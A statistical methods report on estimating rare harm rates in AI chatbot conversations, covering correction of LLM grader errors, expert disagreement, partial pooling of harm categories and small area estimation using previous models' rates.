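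In simulations by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while a multicalibrated estimator stayed close to unbiased. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They warn that the calibration data should cover the main ways the target populations may differ. The technique is practical at scale. *Beyond average*, from the London School of Economics, reports that a multicalibration method significantly outperformed 24 of 27 live models at Meta that used a standard calibration method, but that test measured the quality of predictions, not of prevalence estimates.

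For rare harms, the obstacle is again a shortage of cases. If experts have confirmed 29 cases of extremism and the auditor wants calibration within ten groups, each group has about three cases on average. Multicalibration by topic also fails in the top row of the table if a new model breaks the policy twice as often on the same topics, because a larger share of the flags in each topic would be correct. Developers should therefore recheck the grader after every model release, whichever correction they use.

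### Why agreement among graders proves little

Running several graders may cost less than hiring experts, but their agreement is not a reliable substitute for expert judgment. Language models learn from similar data and often from each other's outputs, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If three graders made independent errors and each wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 1,000, all three would wrongly flag the same turn once in a billion. If they shared 2% of their false alarms, unanimous flags would include 2 false alarms per 100,000 turns, nearly half the true rate for extremism.

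Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside information about the graders' accuracy, their labels are consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, however many models or prompts are used. This is because the graders might all be responding to something unrelated to the true label. Even assuming that violations receive at least as many flags as harmless items does not narrow this range.

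In a test on 1,000 text items, 65% of which experts had judged toxic, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 made the same errors more often than they would have if their errors were independent. All three wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic items, compared with the 0.27% expected from their individual false positive rates if their errors were independent. All three also missed the same 14.2% of the toxic items, compared with an expected 4.5%. Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors aren't necessarily independent.

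An auditor who knows only limits on the error rates can still calculate a range. If the false positive rate is at most *f*ₘₐₓ and the sensitivity at least *r*ₘᵢₙ, then

(*q* − *f*ₘₐₓ)/(1 − *f*ₘₐₓ) ≤ *p* ≤ *q*/*r*ₘᵢₙ,

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. In the toxicity data this gave 49.7% to 70.7%, or 46.8% to 74.4% after an allowance for uncertainty about the error rates. If the researchers had kept only the number of models that flagged each item, without recording which ones, the first range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%. Auditors should therefore store each grader's label separately.

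The grader flagged 14.1 of every 100,000 turns for extremism. If its false positive rate is at most 12 per 100,000 and its sensitivity is at least 70%, the true rate is between 2.1 and 20.2 per 100,000. If the false positive rate could be as high as 15, the lower limit is zero. Having experts read the 99 flagged turns narrows the range to between 4.1 and 5.9, ignoring sampling error, so a few hours of expert work can be more useful than another grader.

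### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the expert's label as correct, but the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply had a correct label, and each clinician independently chose it with probability *a*, two clinicians would agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 71% to 77% would then mean that each clinician is right 82% to 87% of the time.

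Those clinicians were judging replies in serious mental health situations, so their disagreement is weak evidence about ordinary harmless turns. It is more relevant to turns a grader has flagged, many of which are borderline. Suppose three experts read the 99 flagged turns, of which 29 are real violations, and each expert is independently right 85% of the time.

| Rule for counting a violation | Turns counted | Rate per 100,000 |
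| --- | --- | --- |
| All three experts agree | 18 | 2.6 |
| At least two agree | 31 | 4.5 |
| At least one says so | 56 | 8.0 |

The rule for combining the experts' judgments changes the rate by a factor of three. A majority vote comes closest to the true figure of 4.1 because independent mistakes partly cancel. It helps less if the experts misread the policy in the same way. If they disagree because the policy is unclear, there may be no true figure, and a different panel could give a different majority. A report should therefore state its rule and how often the experts disagreed.

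High agreement between experts can also be misleading, because two experts who called every turn in a random sample of traffic harmless would always agree, even if they missed every violation. An expert who mistakenly marked one harmless turn in 10,000 as a violation would add 10 per 100,000 to the rate, just as the grader did. Someone should check every violation that a single expert finds in a random sample, because real cases are so rare that even a couple of mistakes can noticeably change the estimated rate.

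### How grading errors mislead pooling

OpenAI uses a separate prompt for each category, so each category can have its own error rates. This creates a problem for partial pooling, which pulls categories' rates towards a common value. Suppose the extremism prompt wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per 100,000, while the prompts for mental health and self-harm each wrongly flag 1. An auditor who moved each measured rate halfway to the average of the three would get the following rates per 100,000.

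| Category | True rate | Measured rate | After moving halfway to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

Pooling improves the estimate for extremism, but it is still more than twice the true value. The estimate for self-harm gets worse, going from 17% too high to 67% too high. If the extremism prompt had been as accurate as the other two, the pooled estimate for self-harm would have been only 27% too high, so most of the increase comes from the fault in the extremism prompt. No category stands out after pooling, which makes the pooled figures look more plausible than the raw ones, so nobody may think to check that prompt.

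Equal error rates across categories can make the categories look more alike than they are. With 10 false alarms per 100,000 in every category, the true rates of 3.7 for self-harm and 11.4 for non-violent wrongdoing become measured rates of 13.3 and 20.3. The second rate is now about 1.5 times the first instead of three times. A pooling model that estimates how much categories vary would underestimate this difference and could pull the two estimates too close together. Grading more turns would narrow the model's uncertainty without removing the false alarms.

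Sharing one average correction across tasks is risky for the same reason, because it biases the results when the grader's errors differ between tasks. If one prompt adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 and another adds none, subtracting 5 from both leaves one rate too high and the other too low. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) instead uses other tasks to learn how the grader's scores relate to human labels, then corrects the remaining error with labels from the task itself. This narrowed the confidence intervals in a study of language models' answers about the 2024 US election. The paper also proves that the method improves on PPI++ in large samples only if the relationship between scores and labels is nonlinear. A yes-or-no flag always has a linear relationship to the true label because it has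 only two values, so the grader would have to give scores with more than two values for the method to help.

An auditor who wants to pool rates should therefore first correct each category's rate using expert checks from that category, then give the pooling model the corrected rates with their larger standard errors.

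## Partial pooling across categories

Even with corrected labels, most categories have only a few cases. Partial pooling makes each category's estimate more stable by also using the cases in the other categories. In the running example, the 20,000 turns contain 63 cases across eleven categories. The average category therefore has 5.7 cases, or 28.6 per 100,000 turns.

An auditor who uses no pooling reports the eleven direct estimates. Complete pooling gives every category the same rate, 28.6, which is nearly eight times the true rate for self-harm and about a quarter of the true rate for sexual content. Partial pooling reports something in between:

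pooled estimate = *w* × direct estimate + (1 − *w*) × common value,

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and comes from the data. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025), a study of young psychiatric inpatients with autism, describes the two extremes as maximal underfitting and maximal overfitting. Complete pooling ignored the differences between patients, while separate models were unreliable for patients with few recorded episodes.

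Complete pooling, which assigns every category a single common rate, would work very badly for harm categories. Its squared errors over the eleven categories sum to about 10,700, compared with about 1,477 for the direct estimates.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975) gave the best-known demonstration of partial pooling in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 major league players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They compared the obvious prediction, that each player's average would stay the same, with predictions from an estimator that James and Stein had published in 1961.

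They first transformed the averages so that each had a sampling variance of about 1. If *X*ᵢ is player *i*'s transformed average, *X̄* the mean over all *k* players and *V* = Σ(*X*ᵢ − *X̄*)², the estimate is

*X̄* + (1 − (*k* − 3)/*V*)(*X*ᵢ − *X̄*).

If all 18 players had the same ability, luck alone would make *V* about 17 on average. The actual value was about 19, so nearly all of the differences between players could be luck. The formula therefore gives each player's own record a weight of only 0.209.

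The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01. Thurman Munson started at .178, the estimator raised his prediction to .244, and he hit .316 for the rest of the season. The predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players and got worse for three. One of the three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was known to be an unusually good hitter. He started at .400, the estimator predicted .290, and he hit .346.

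James and Stein's theorem guarantees a lower total error. For three or more independent, normally distributed estimates with equal known variances, moving them all towards any fixed guess gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. When the common value is itself the average of the estimates, as here, there must be at least four. The expected total is then at most

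*k* − (*k* − 3)²/(*k* − 3 + Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²),

compared with *k* for the separate estimates, where the θᵢ are the true values and θ̄ is their mean. The gain is large if the true values are close together and almost disappears if they are far apart.

The theorem's guarantee does not apply to individual estimates. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for one of *k* components can be up to about *k*/4 times its value without shrinkage. With 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times.

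### Why the baseball formula fails for harm rates

The 18 players all had the same number of at-bats, so all of them got the same weight. When precision varies, the usual weight for category *i* is

*w*ᵢ = σ²/(σ² + *s*ᵢ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories and *s*ᵢ is the standard error of category *i*'s direct estimate. In a survey of the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, Efron and Morris used weights of this kind. The city with the highest recorded prevalence was 29% above the level expected for its age mix, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and its estimate fell to 3.5% above. The second city was 21% above with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%, so the two cities changed places.

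Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, show when such weights are safe. Total error is sure to fall if the units furthest from the average aren't also the ones with the largest standard errors. They also give an exact condition for a single unit. On average it gains from shrinkage only if its distance from the mean, measured in multiples of σ, is at most

√(2 + *s*ᵢ²/σ²).

Harm rates violate the first condition, because the standard error of a count grows with the count. Sexual content has the rate furthest from the average and the largest standard error. Its rate is 2.6σ above the mean, which exceeds its limit of 1.6. If the auditor used these weights with the true standard errors, sexual content would keep only 64% of its distance from the mean, and the standard formula would raise the expected total squared error from about 1,560 to about 1,920.

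Estimating the standard errors from the sample would create another problem. Categories with no cases would get a standard error of zero and therefore a weight of 1, so their estimates would stay at zero. Both problems come from treating counts of rare events as if they followed a bell curve.

### The gamma-Poisson model

A better model treats the observed count *y*ᵢ in category *i* as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Its mean, μᵢ, is the number of cases the category would have on average in a sample of this size. The model also assumes that the μᵢ come from a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*, which has mean *a*/*b* and variance *a*/*b*². A gamma distribution covers only positive values and has a long right tail.

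By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of μᵢ after seeing the count is proportional to the product of the two:

μᵢ^(*y*ᵢ) e^(−μᵢ) × μᵢ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*μᵢ) = μᵢ^(*a*+*y*ᵢ−1) e^(−(*b*+1)μᵢ).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *y*ᵢ and rate *b* + 1. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

(*a* + *y*ᵢ)/(*b* + 1) = *w y*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) *a*/*b*, with *w* = 1/(1 + *b*).

The counts provide *a* and *b*. Under the model, the counts have mean *a*/*b* and variance *a*/*b* + *a*/*b*², where the first part of the variance is luck and the second is real variation between categories. In the running example, the mean is 5.73 and the variance 58.6. Subtracting the luck leaves 52.9, so

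*b* = 5.73/52.9 = 0.108, *a* = 0.108 × 5.73 = 0.62 and *w* = 1/1.108 = 0.90.

Each category's new estimate is therefore a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on its own estimate and 10% on the common value of 28.6. The estimates for mental health and extremism, which had no observed cases, both rise from 0 to 2.8 per 100,000, closer to their true rates of 5.2 and 4.6. The estimate for sexual content falls from 135 to 125, closer to the true rate of 110.2. The estimate for self-harm gets worse, rising from 10 to 11.8 when the true rate is 3.7.

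The total squared error falls from 1,477 to 1,084. Seven of the eleven estimates improve and four get worse. The entire reduction comes from sexual content, and the combined squared error of the other ten categories rises slightly.

This is a single invented sample, and pooling helps more here than it would on average. If the auditor kept the same *w* and common value and drew many new samples from the true rates, total squared error would average about 1,370 with pooling and 1,560 without, a reduction of 12%. Estimates for the three rarest categories would be slightly less accurate on average with pooling, because the common value is far above their true rates.

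A gain of 12% is close to the 10% limit that the statistician John Tukey predicted in 1972 for such methods in practical situations, according to Efron and Morris. Their own three examples did far better, but they had picked them because they expected the method to work well. The gain is larger when the true values differ less relative to the noise. Hull and Kolesár estimate a 24% reduction in mean squared error for the effects of elementary schools on test scores in one North Carolina district. Harm rates in a sample of 20,000 turns are noisy, but they also differ enormously.

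### Pooling on the log-odds scale

The highest of the eleven true rates is thirty times the lowest. On the ordinary scale, sexual content dominates both the common value and the estimate of how much categories vary. A multilevel logistic model compares rates by their ratios instead:

*y*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*ᵢ), log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = α + *u*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

The left side of the middle equation is the log-odds. For rates this low, it nearly equals the logarithm of the rate, so doubling a rate adds 0.69 whether the rate is 5 or 50 per 100,000. The typical category has log-odds α, and σ now measures the spread between categories on the log scale. The estimates have no simple formula, so software usually computes them by simulation.

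A fair comparison gives the log-odds model the same mean and variance for the true rates as the gamma-Poisson model, which requires a median rate of 17.7 per 100,000 and a σ of 0.98. The eleven true rates have a geometric mean of 16.4 per 100,000 and a standard deviation of 1.10 on the log scale, so the fit is reasonable.

| Category | True rate | Direct | Gamma-Poisson | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
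| Sexual content | 110.2 | 135 | 125 | 125 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 5 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
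| Self-harm | 3.7 | 10 | 11.8 | 12.5 |

The log-odds estimates have a total squared error of about 1,180, slightly higher than that of the gamma-Poisson estimates in this sample. This is mainly because harassment happened to have few cases and the log-odds model moves its estimate further down.

The two models give similar estimates for sexual content, but their estimates for categories with no cases differ by a factor of more than two, even though both models have the same mean and variance. A gamma distribution with a shape below 1 is densest near zero. Here it implies that about one category in ten has a true rate below 1 per 100,000, while the log-odds model implies fewer than one in 500. A sample with no cases can't show which model is right, so the estimate for such a category depends heavily on the auditor's choice of distribution.

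Pooling also makes the estimate for a rare category less variable, but not necessarily more accurate. Over repeated samples at the true self-harm rate, the direct estimate averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 4.3. The log-odds estimate, with α and σ held fixed, has a standard deviation of only 2.7 but averages 8.6, and its typical error is 5.6, which is larger than the direct estimate's. Pooling works badly for self-harm because it is the rarest of the eleven categories, so its estimate is always pulled up. Estimates for categories nearer the middle become more accurate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the typical error falls from 7.5 to about 5.9.

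### Estimating the spread from few categories

The amount of pooling depends on σ, and eleven categories provide limited information about it. If σ is too small, the model pulls the estimates too close together, and if it is too large, the estimates stay almost as noisy as they were without pooling. A Bayesian analysis puts a prior on σ, and *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that the choice of prior can matter a great deal.

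For years, many analysts used an inverse-gamma prior on σ² with both parameters set to a tiny number such as 0.001, believing it was neutral. On the scale of σ, this prior has a sharp peak near zero. The data can never rule out that all groups are identical, so they can't counteract the peak, and the group estimates end up too close together. Gelman demonstrated this with test-coaching experiments in eight schools. With a uniform prior on σ, the data supported values up to about 20 points, with a slight tail beyond, while the inverse-gamma priors pushed the estimate of σ towards zero.

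With only three of the schools, the uniform prior allowed implausibly large values of σ. Gelman instead used a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, with a scale of 25 points. He recommends a uniform prior as a starting point, and a half-Cauchy or similar prior when there are fewer than about five groups.

Eleven categories are probably enough for a uniform prior on σ, but a family of three subcategories is too small. For harm rates on the log-odds scale, a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 would be sensible. If σ is 1, about two-thirds of categories have rates within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one, and the prior's long tail allows much larger differences.

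Auditors should be careful about copying priors from other AI evaluations, which may assume too little variation between categories. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing test results with multilevel models. In one example, the spread in log-odds between two task domains has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This prior puts only about a 5% chance on a spread above 0.2, at which typical rates differ from the common rate by about 20%. Thousands of answers per domain could outweigh the prior in that example. The published harm rates have a spread of 1.1, and a category with two cases could do little to outweigh such a narrow prior.

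### Families of categories and successive models

Harm taxonomies are often nested, with broad families divided into narrower categories. The model can have an effect for each level:

log-odds of category *c* in family *f* = α + *g*_f + *u*_fc.

The family effects *g* and the category effects *u* each have their own spread. The estimate for a subcategory with few cases moves mostly towards its family's rate, and the estimate for a family with few cases moves towards the overall rate. Luettgau and colleagues use this structure for benchmarks grouped by subject, so a low score on one reasoning test affects the estimate for another.

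Families should contain categories with similar rates, and a policy's headings may not group them that way. The published rate for sexual content involving minors is about a ninth of the rate for other sexual content, though the two would naturally go in the same family. With few cases, the model would then pull the estimate for the more serious category up towards the estimate for the more common one.

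Effects can also cross instead of nest. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), several people judged chatbot replies to statements that signalled suicide risk. Its logistic model has one effect for each statement and another for each judge, so the researchers can separate differences between statements from differences between judges. A developer who follows the same categories through several model versions can write

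log-odds of category *c* in version *v* = α + *u*_c + *h*_v + *d*_cv.

The version effect *h*_v multiplies the rate in every category by the same factor. If *h*_v is −0.69 for a new model, its rate in every category is about half the usual one. The last term, *d*_cv, allows one category to change differently from the rest. It adds one parameter for every combination of category and version, but leaving it out means assuming that no version can get worse in one category alone.

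Omitting *d*_cv could hide a change like the one in extremism, whose published rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 (an increase of 1.75 on the log scale). If most other categories had halved, a model without *d*_cv would estimate that extremism had halved too. A model with the term can capture the rise if there are enough cases. With 32 cases in 700,000 turns, most of the rise would remain after pooling. With one case in 20,000 turns, *d*_cv would stay close to zero and the estimate would mostly follow the other categories.

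A developer also has only a few versions to compare. OpenAI's published rates cover four versions, so estimating the spread of *h*_v requires the kind of prior that Gelman recommends when there are few groups.

### Are harm categories exchangeable?

The main objection to pooling concerns both models' assumption that the categories' rates are draws from one distribution. This assumption makes sense only if the categories are exchangeable, meaning that the auditor has no reason beforehand to expect a higher rate in one than in another, so swapping their names would not change what the auditor expects. The rates of exchangeable categories can still turn out to be very different.

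The Bayesian justification for pooling requires exchangeability, but some other arguments for pooling do not. Hull and Kolesár, like James and Stein, prove their results for fixed true values, without assuming that those values were drawn from a distribution. Someone who rejects exchangeability can therefore still accept that pooling may lower the total error.

The objection's next premise is that auditors know which categories are more common, and they do once someone has published rates. Harassment was about 14 times as common as extremism in GPT-5.4's traffic, so auditors who have seen those figures should not treat the two as interchangeable for the next model. The usual answer is to pull each category's estimate towards its own predicted rate, which treats categories as exchangeable only after allowing for what is known about them.

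Pooling towards a single common value therefore moves some estimates, such as the one for self-harm in the running example, in a direction the auditor already knows to be wrong. This is a strong argument against simple pooling when earlier rates exist, but a weaker one when the taxonomy is new and nobody has measured its rates.

The most serious concern about pooling is that it moves an estimate further the more that estimate differs from the rest. A safety report exists largely to find the category that has gone wrong, and pooling could hide that category. The danger is small in the running example, because the categories differ so much that each one's own estimate gets 90% of the weight. It is much greater when the other categories are alike.

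Suppose an auditor samples 20,000 turns and finds no cases in two categories, one case in each of six categories, two cases in each of two others, and five cases in the eleventh. The mean count is 1.36 and the variance is 1.85, so most of the variation looks like chance and *w* is only 0.26. The direct estimate for the eleventh category is 25 per 100,000, and the gamma-Poisson model reduces it to 11.6. If the category's true rate is 25, the model's estimate is too low by more than half.

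Partial pooling reasonably lowers the estimate for a category with a high count, since some categories will have high counts by chance. But a category with one expected case would produce five or more only 0.4% of the time, and at least one of eleven such categories would do so in only about 4% of samples. The auditor should therefore investigate the five cases rather than rely on the pooled estimate alone. Pooled estimates are a poor way to detect unusual categories, though they may still give the lowest total error.

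### Ways to protect an unusual category

One remedy is to pool only within groups of similar categories. An auditor who had known beforehand, perhaps from an earlier model, that the seven rarest categories in the running example were all rare could have fitted a gamma-Poisson model to those seven alone. That model would use a common value of 10 per 100,000 and a weight of 0.40. The estimates for mental health and extremism would each become 6, and the estimate for violence would fall from 25 to 16. The squared error for the seven would fall from 265 to 74, compared with 244 when all eleven are pooled. The estimate for self-harm would stay at 10, so it would not improve, but it would avoid the upward pull.

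This is a favourable case because the grouping uses the true rates. An auditor who grouped categories by their counts in the same sample would treat chance differences as real ones. Smaller groups also provide less information about the spread, and the remaining group here would have only four members. With a weight of 0.40, the estimate for a category that truly differed from its group would move 60% of the way to the group's average. In a simulation by Efron and Morris, splitting 17 quantities into two groups lowered the total error only from 10.2 to 9.9, compared with 18.9 without shrinkage.

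Another remedy is to assume a distribution with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional extreme category. *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa, 2019) starts from the gamma-Poisson model, which moves every count a fixed share of the way towards the average. With a weight of 0.90 and the common value of the running example, that model lowers a count of 27 by about 2 and would lower a count of 270 by about 26. The paper instead gives each category its own scale, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Under an inverse-gamma distribution, the reduction for very large counts levels off at a fixed number of cases, and under an even heavier-tailed one it shrinks to zero. Small counts still move strongly towards the average.

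They applied both versions to crime counts in the Tokyo area and found hotspots that the ordinary gamma-Poisson model missed. In their simulations, the inverse-gamma version gave better estimates for small counts, while the heavier-tailed one gave more reliable intervals for large ones. *Inference on High-Dimensional Sparse Count Data* (2015) proposes a related prior for data with many counts that are small but not necessarily zero. That assumption seems realistic for harms, because a category with no cases in a sample rarely has a true rate of exactly zero.

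A heavy-tailed prior avoids shrinking a category's estimate much only when the count is large enough to be strong evidence of an outlier. When categories average one case, a count of five is weak evidence under any of these priors, so the model would still pull that category's estimate substantially toward the average. A prior with tails heavy enough to prevent this would do little to stabilize the estimates for the other categories.

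The most direct remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move, which Efron and Morris call limited translation. In the baseball data, full shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations, and they tried limiting the move to 0.68. His predicted average became .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. The limit reduced the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, while keeping 80% of the method's expected savings in total error.

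In that same season, the limit raised the total squared error from 5.01 to about 5.8. Munson's early average was misleadingly low, and the limit kept his prediction closer to it, so its error grew by more than a third. In the example with five cases, the same limit of 0.68 standard errors would give an estimate of 17.4 per 100,000 instead of 11.6. That is better if the true rate is 25 and worse if the five cases were a fluke. The limit is probably still worth using in a safety report, because it is easy to explain and the auditor can set it before seeing the counts.

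### Tests on AI evaluations

Researchers have applied these models mostly to benchmarks, where the outcomes are far more common than harms in ordinary traffic. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues first analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their multilevel model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging over all questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The model's estimate of overall performance is instead midway between the two domains' rates. Weighting domains equally may suit a benchmark, but estimating prevalence requires weighting each kind of traffic by its actual share.

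A larger example covers 11,650 attempts by four AI models at GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary from task to task, predicted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. The ordinary model could also fit harm data poorly if a few users or prompts account for most violations.

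Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. However, their examples show how to use the framework and do not compare its estimates with known true rates, so they provide little evidence about how accurate pooling is when data are scarce.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped test prompts by similarity of meaning, because near-duplicates provide little new information, and assumed that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. On four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models, this reduced the average prediction error on held-out data by 4% to 73%. They also found that standard methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

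Those gains are evidence for clustering more than for partial pooling. The method pools completely within each cluster and not at all between clusters, and it gives each cluster's rate a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The success rates were also far higher than harm rates. The lowest was around 4%, about a thousand times the published self-harm rate. When each prompt was its own cluster, the uniform prior raised that estimate from 4% to 7%. The distortion would be much larger for rare harms. If an auditor divided 20,000 turns into 2,000 clusters of ten and found almost no cases, the prior would raise the estimated overall rate to about 8%.

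Pooling does not always help, even when the pooled items are related. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied James-Stein shrinkage to forecasts for clusters of related questions, but this did not meaningfully improve the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Versions that allowed unequal variances or used the log-odds scale did no better, so the choice of formula probably does not explain the result.

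An auditor can check whether pooling helps with their own data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without partial pooling across five laboratory tasks and chose the pooled version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each observation from all the others. The same comparison for harm categories would show whether pooling improves predictions overall. It could still favour a model that pulls one unusual category's estimate too close to the others, because a few badly predicted cases have little effect on the total.

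## Regression on what is known about each category

Simple pooling pulls every category towards the same value, even when the auditor knows that the categories differ. OpenAI measured GPT-5.2, the model before GPT-5.4 in its data, at 88.7 per 100,000 turns for sexual content and 5.1 for self-harm. An auditor with those figures has no reason to pull both categories towards a shared value of 28.6. Small area estimation pulls each category's estimate towards a prediction based on what is known about that category.

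Small area estimation takes its name from surveys of counties and towns, but an area can be any group that needs its own estimate, including a harm category. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) calls an area small when its own sample is inadequate for a reliable estimate. The usual remedy is a regression on facts known about each area from another source, such as census data or, for a harm category, the previous AI model's rate.

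A good predictor leaves less variation to estimate from the new sample. The logarithms of the eleven true rates have a standard deviation of 1.10. If the auditor predicts each rate as the GPT-5.2 rate times one common factor, the errors in the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.60.

### The Fay-Herriot estimator

Fay and Herriot published the standard method in 1979. They estimated average income in places with fewer than 1,000 people, where the 1970 US census had collected income from only a sample of residents. Their estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the average for the surrounding county, and the Census Bureau adopted them for a federal programme that shared revenue with local governments.

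The model has two parts. The direct estimate *z*ᵢ for area *i* equals the true value θᵢ plus sampling error, and the true value equals a prediction *m*ᵢ plus whatever the prediction misses:

*z*ᵢ = θᵢ + *e*ᵢ, with *e*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *d*ᵢ)

θᵢ = *m*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ, with *m*ᵢ = α + β*x*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here *x*ᵢ is the predictor, such as last year's figure, and *d*ᵢ is the sampling variance. The most plausible θᵢ is the one that makes both errors small relative to their variances, so it minimises

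(*z*ᵢ − θᵢ)²/*d*ᵢ + (θᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²/σ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (*z*ᵢ − θᵢ)/*d*ᵢ = (θᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/σ², and solving for θᵢ gives the estimator:

γᵢ*z*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)*m*ᵢ, with γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + *d*ᵢ).

This is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the regression prediction. The weight has the same form as in simple pooling, but σ now measures only the variation that the regression doesn't explain. The auditor can estimate σ² from the data because the squared gap between *z*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ should average σ² + *d*ᵢ. The auditor subtracts the known *d*ᵢ from each squared gap, averages the results, and uses zero if the average is negative.

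As a category's sample grows, *d*ᵢ shrinks to zero and the estimate approaches the direct one, however bad the regression is. A bad regression therefore causes errors mainly in categories with small samples, where a regression is most needed.

### Why the method fails when there are no cases

The formula requires *d*ᵢ, which can't be calculated from the area-level figures alone. The usual solution is to estimate each variance from the area's own survey responses and treat it as known (*Unifying small area estimators based on area-level and unit-level models through calibration*, 2024), but this gives the wrong weights for rare harms.

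If σ is 10 per 100,000, the categories with the least evidence move the least. In the running example, violence has five cases and an estimated standard error of 11, so its direct estimate gets a weight of 44%. Self-harm has two cases but an estimated standard error of 7, so its direct estimate gets 67%. The direct estimates for mental health and extremism, which have no cases, get 100% and stay at zero, as they would in simple pooling.

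Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) met the same problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, where they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task. They left out any type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, which removed an average of 0.6 types per sample. In a sample of 20,000 turns, the same rule would remove an average of 1.5 of the eleven harm categories, usually the rarest.

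An auditor can patch the method by calculating each variance from the predicted rate instead of the observed one. It is cleaner to drop the bell curve and model the counts directly:

*y*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*ᵢ), log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = α + β log(previous rateᵢ) + *v*ᵢ.

This method adds a predictor to the multilevel logistic model. It needs no separate variance, and a count of zero is ordinary evidence that the rate is low.

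Unit-level models go further and predict each individual outcome. The standard one, which Battese, Harter and Fuller published in 1988, is a linear regression for each person's value plus an effect for the area. For a yes-or-no label, the natural version is logistic:

log-odds that turn *j* violates category *i* = α + β*x*ᵢⱼ + *v*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢⱼ could be the turn's risk score for that category. The auditor fits the model to the labelled turns, predicts a probability for every logged turn, and averages the predictions. National statistics offices need a census to know the predictors for everyone, but a developer already has its logs.

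A unit-level model can use far more information than eleven previous rates provide, but only 63 of the 220,000 combinations of turn and category in the running example would be violations. If the modeled relation between risk score and violation is wrong for low-scoring turns, the error affects nearly all of the traffic.

### The running example with the previous model's rates

To use GPT-5.2's rates in the running example, the auditor can give each category its own gamma prior, centred on its previous rate. The shape parameter controls how closely the new rate should follow the old one. With a shape of 4, the standard deviation is half the previous rate, and 95% of the prior lies between 0.27 and 2.2 times that rate. If *m*ᵢ is now the number of cases expected in 20,000 turns at the previous rate, the smoothed estimate is

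*w*ᵢ × direct estimate + (1 − *w*ᵢ) × previous rate, with *w*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ/(*m*ᵢ + 4).

All rates in the table are per 100,000 turns. The previous rates include Williams and colleagues' adjustment for small counts, which raises the extremism rate from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Category | True rate | Direct | GPT-5.2 rate | Weight on direct | Smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 135 | 88.7 | 0.82 | 126 |
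| Harassment | 63.4 | 45 | 56.0 | 0.74 | 48 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25 | 17.9 | 0.47 | 21 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 40 | 12.6 | 0.39 | 23 |
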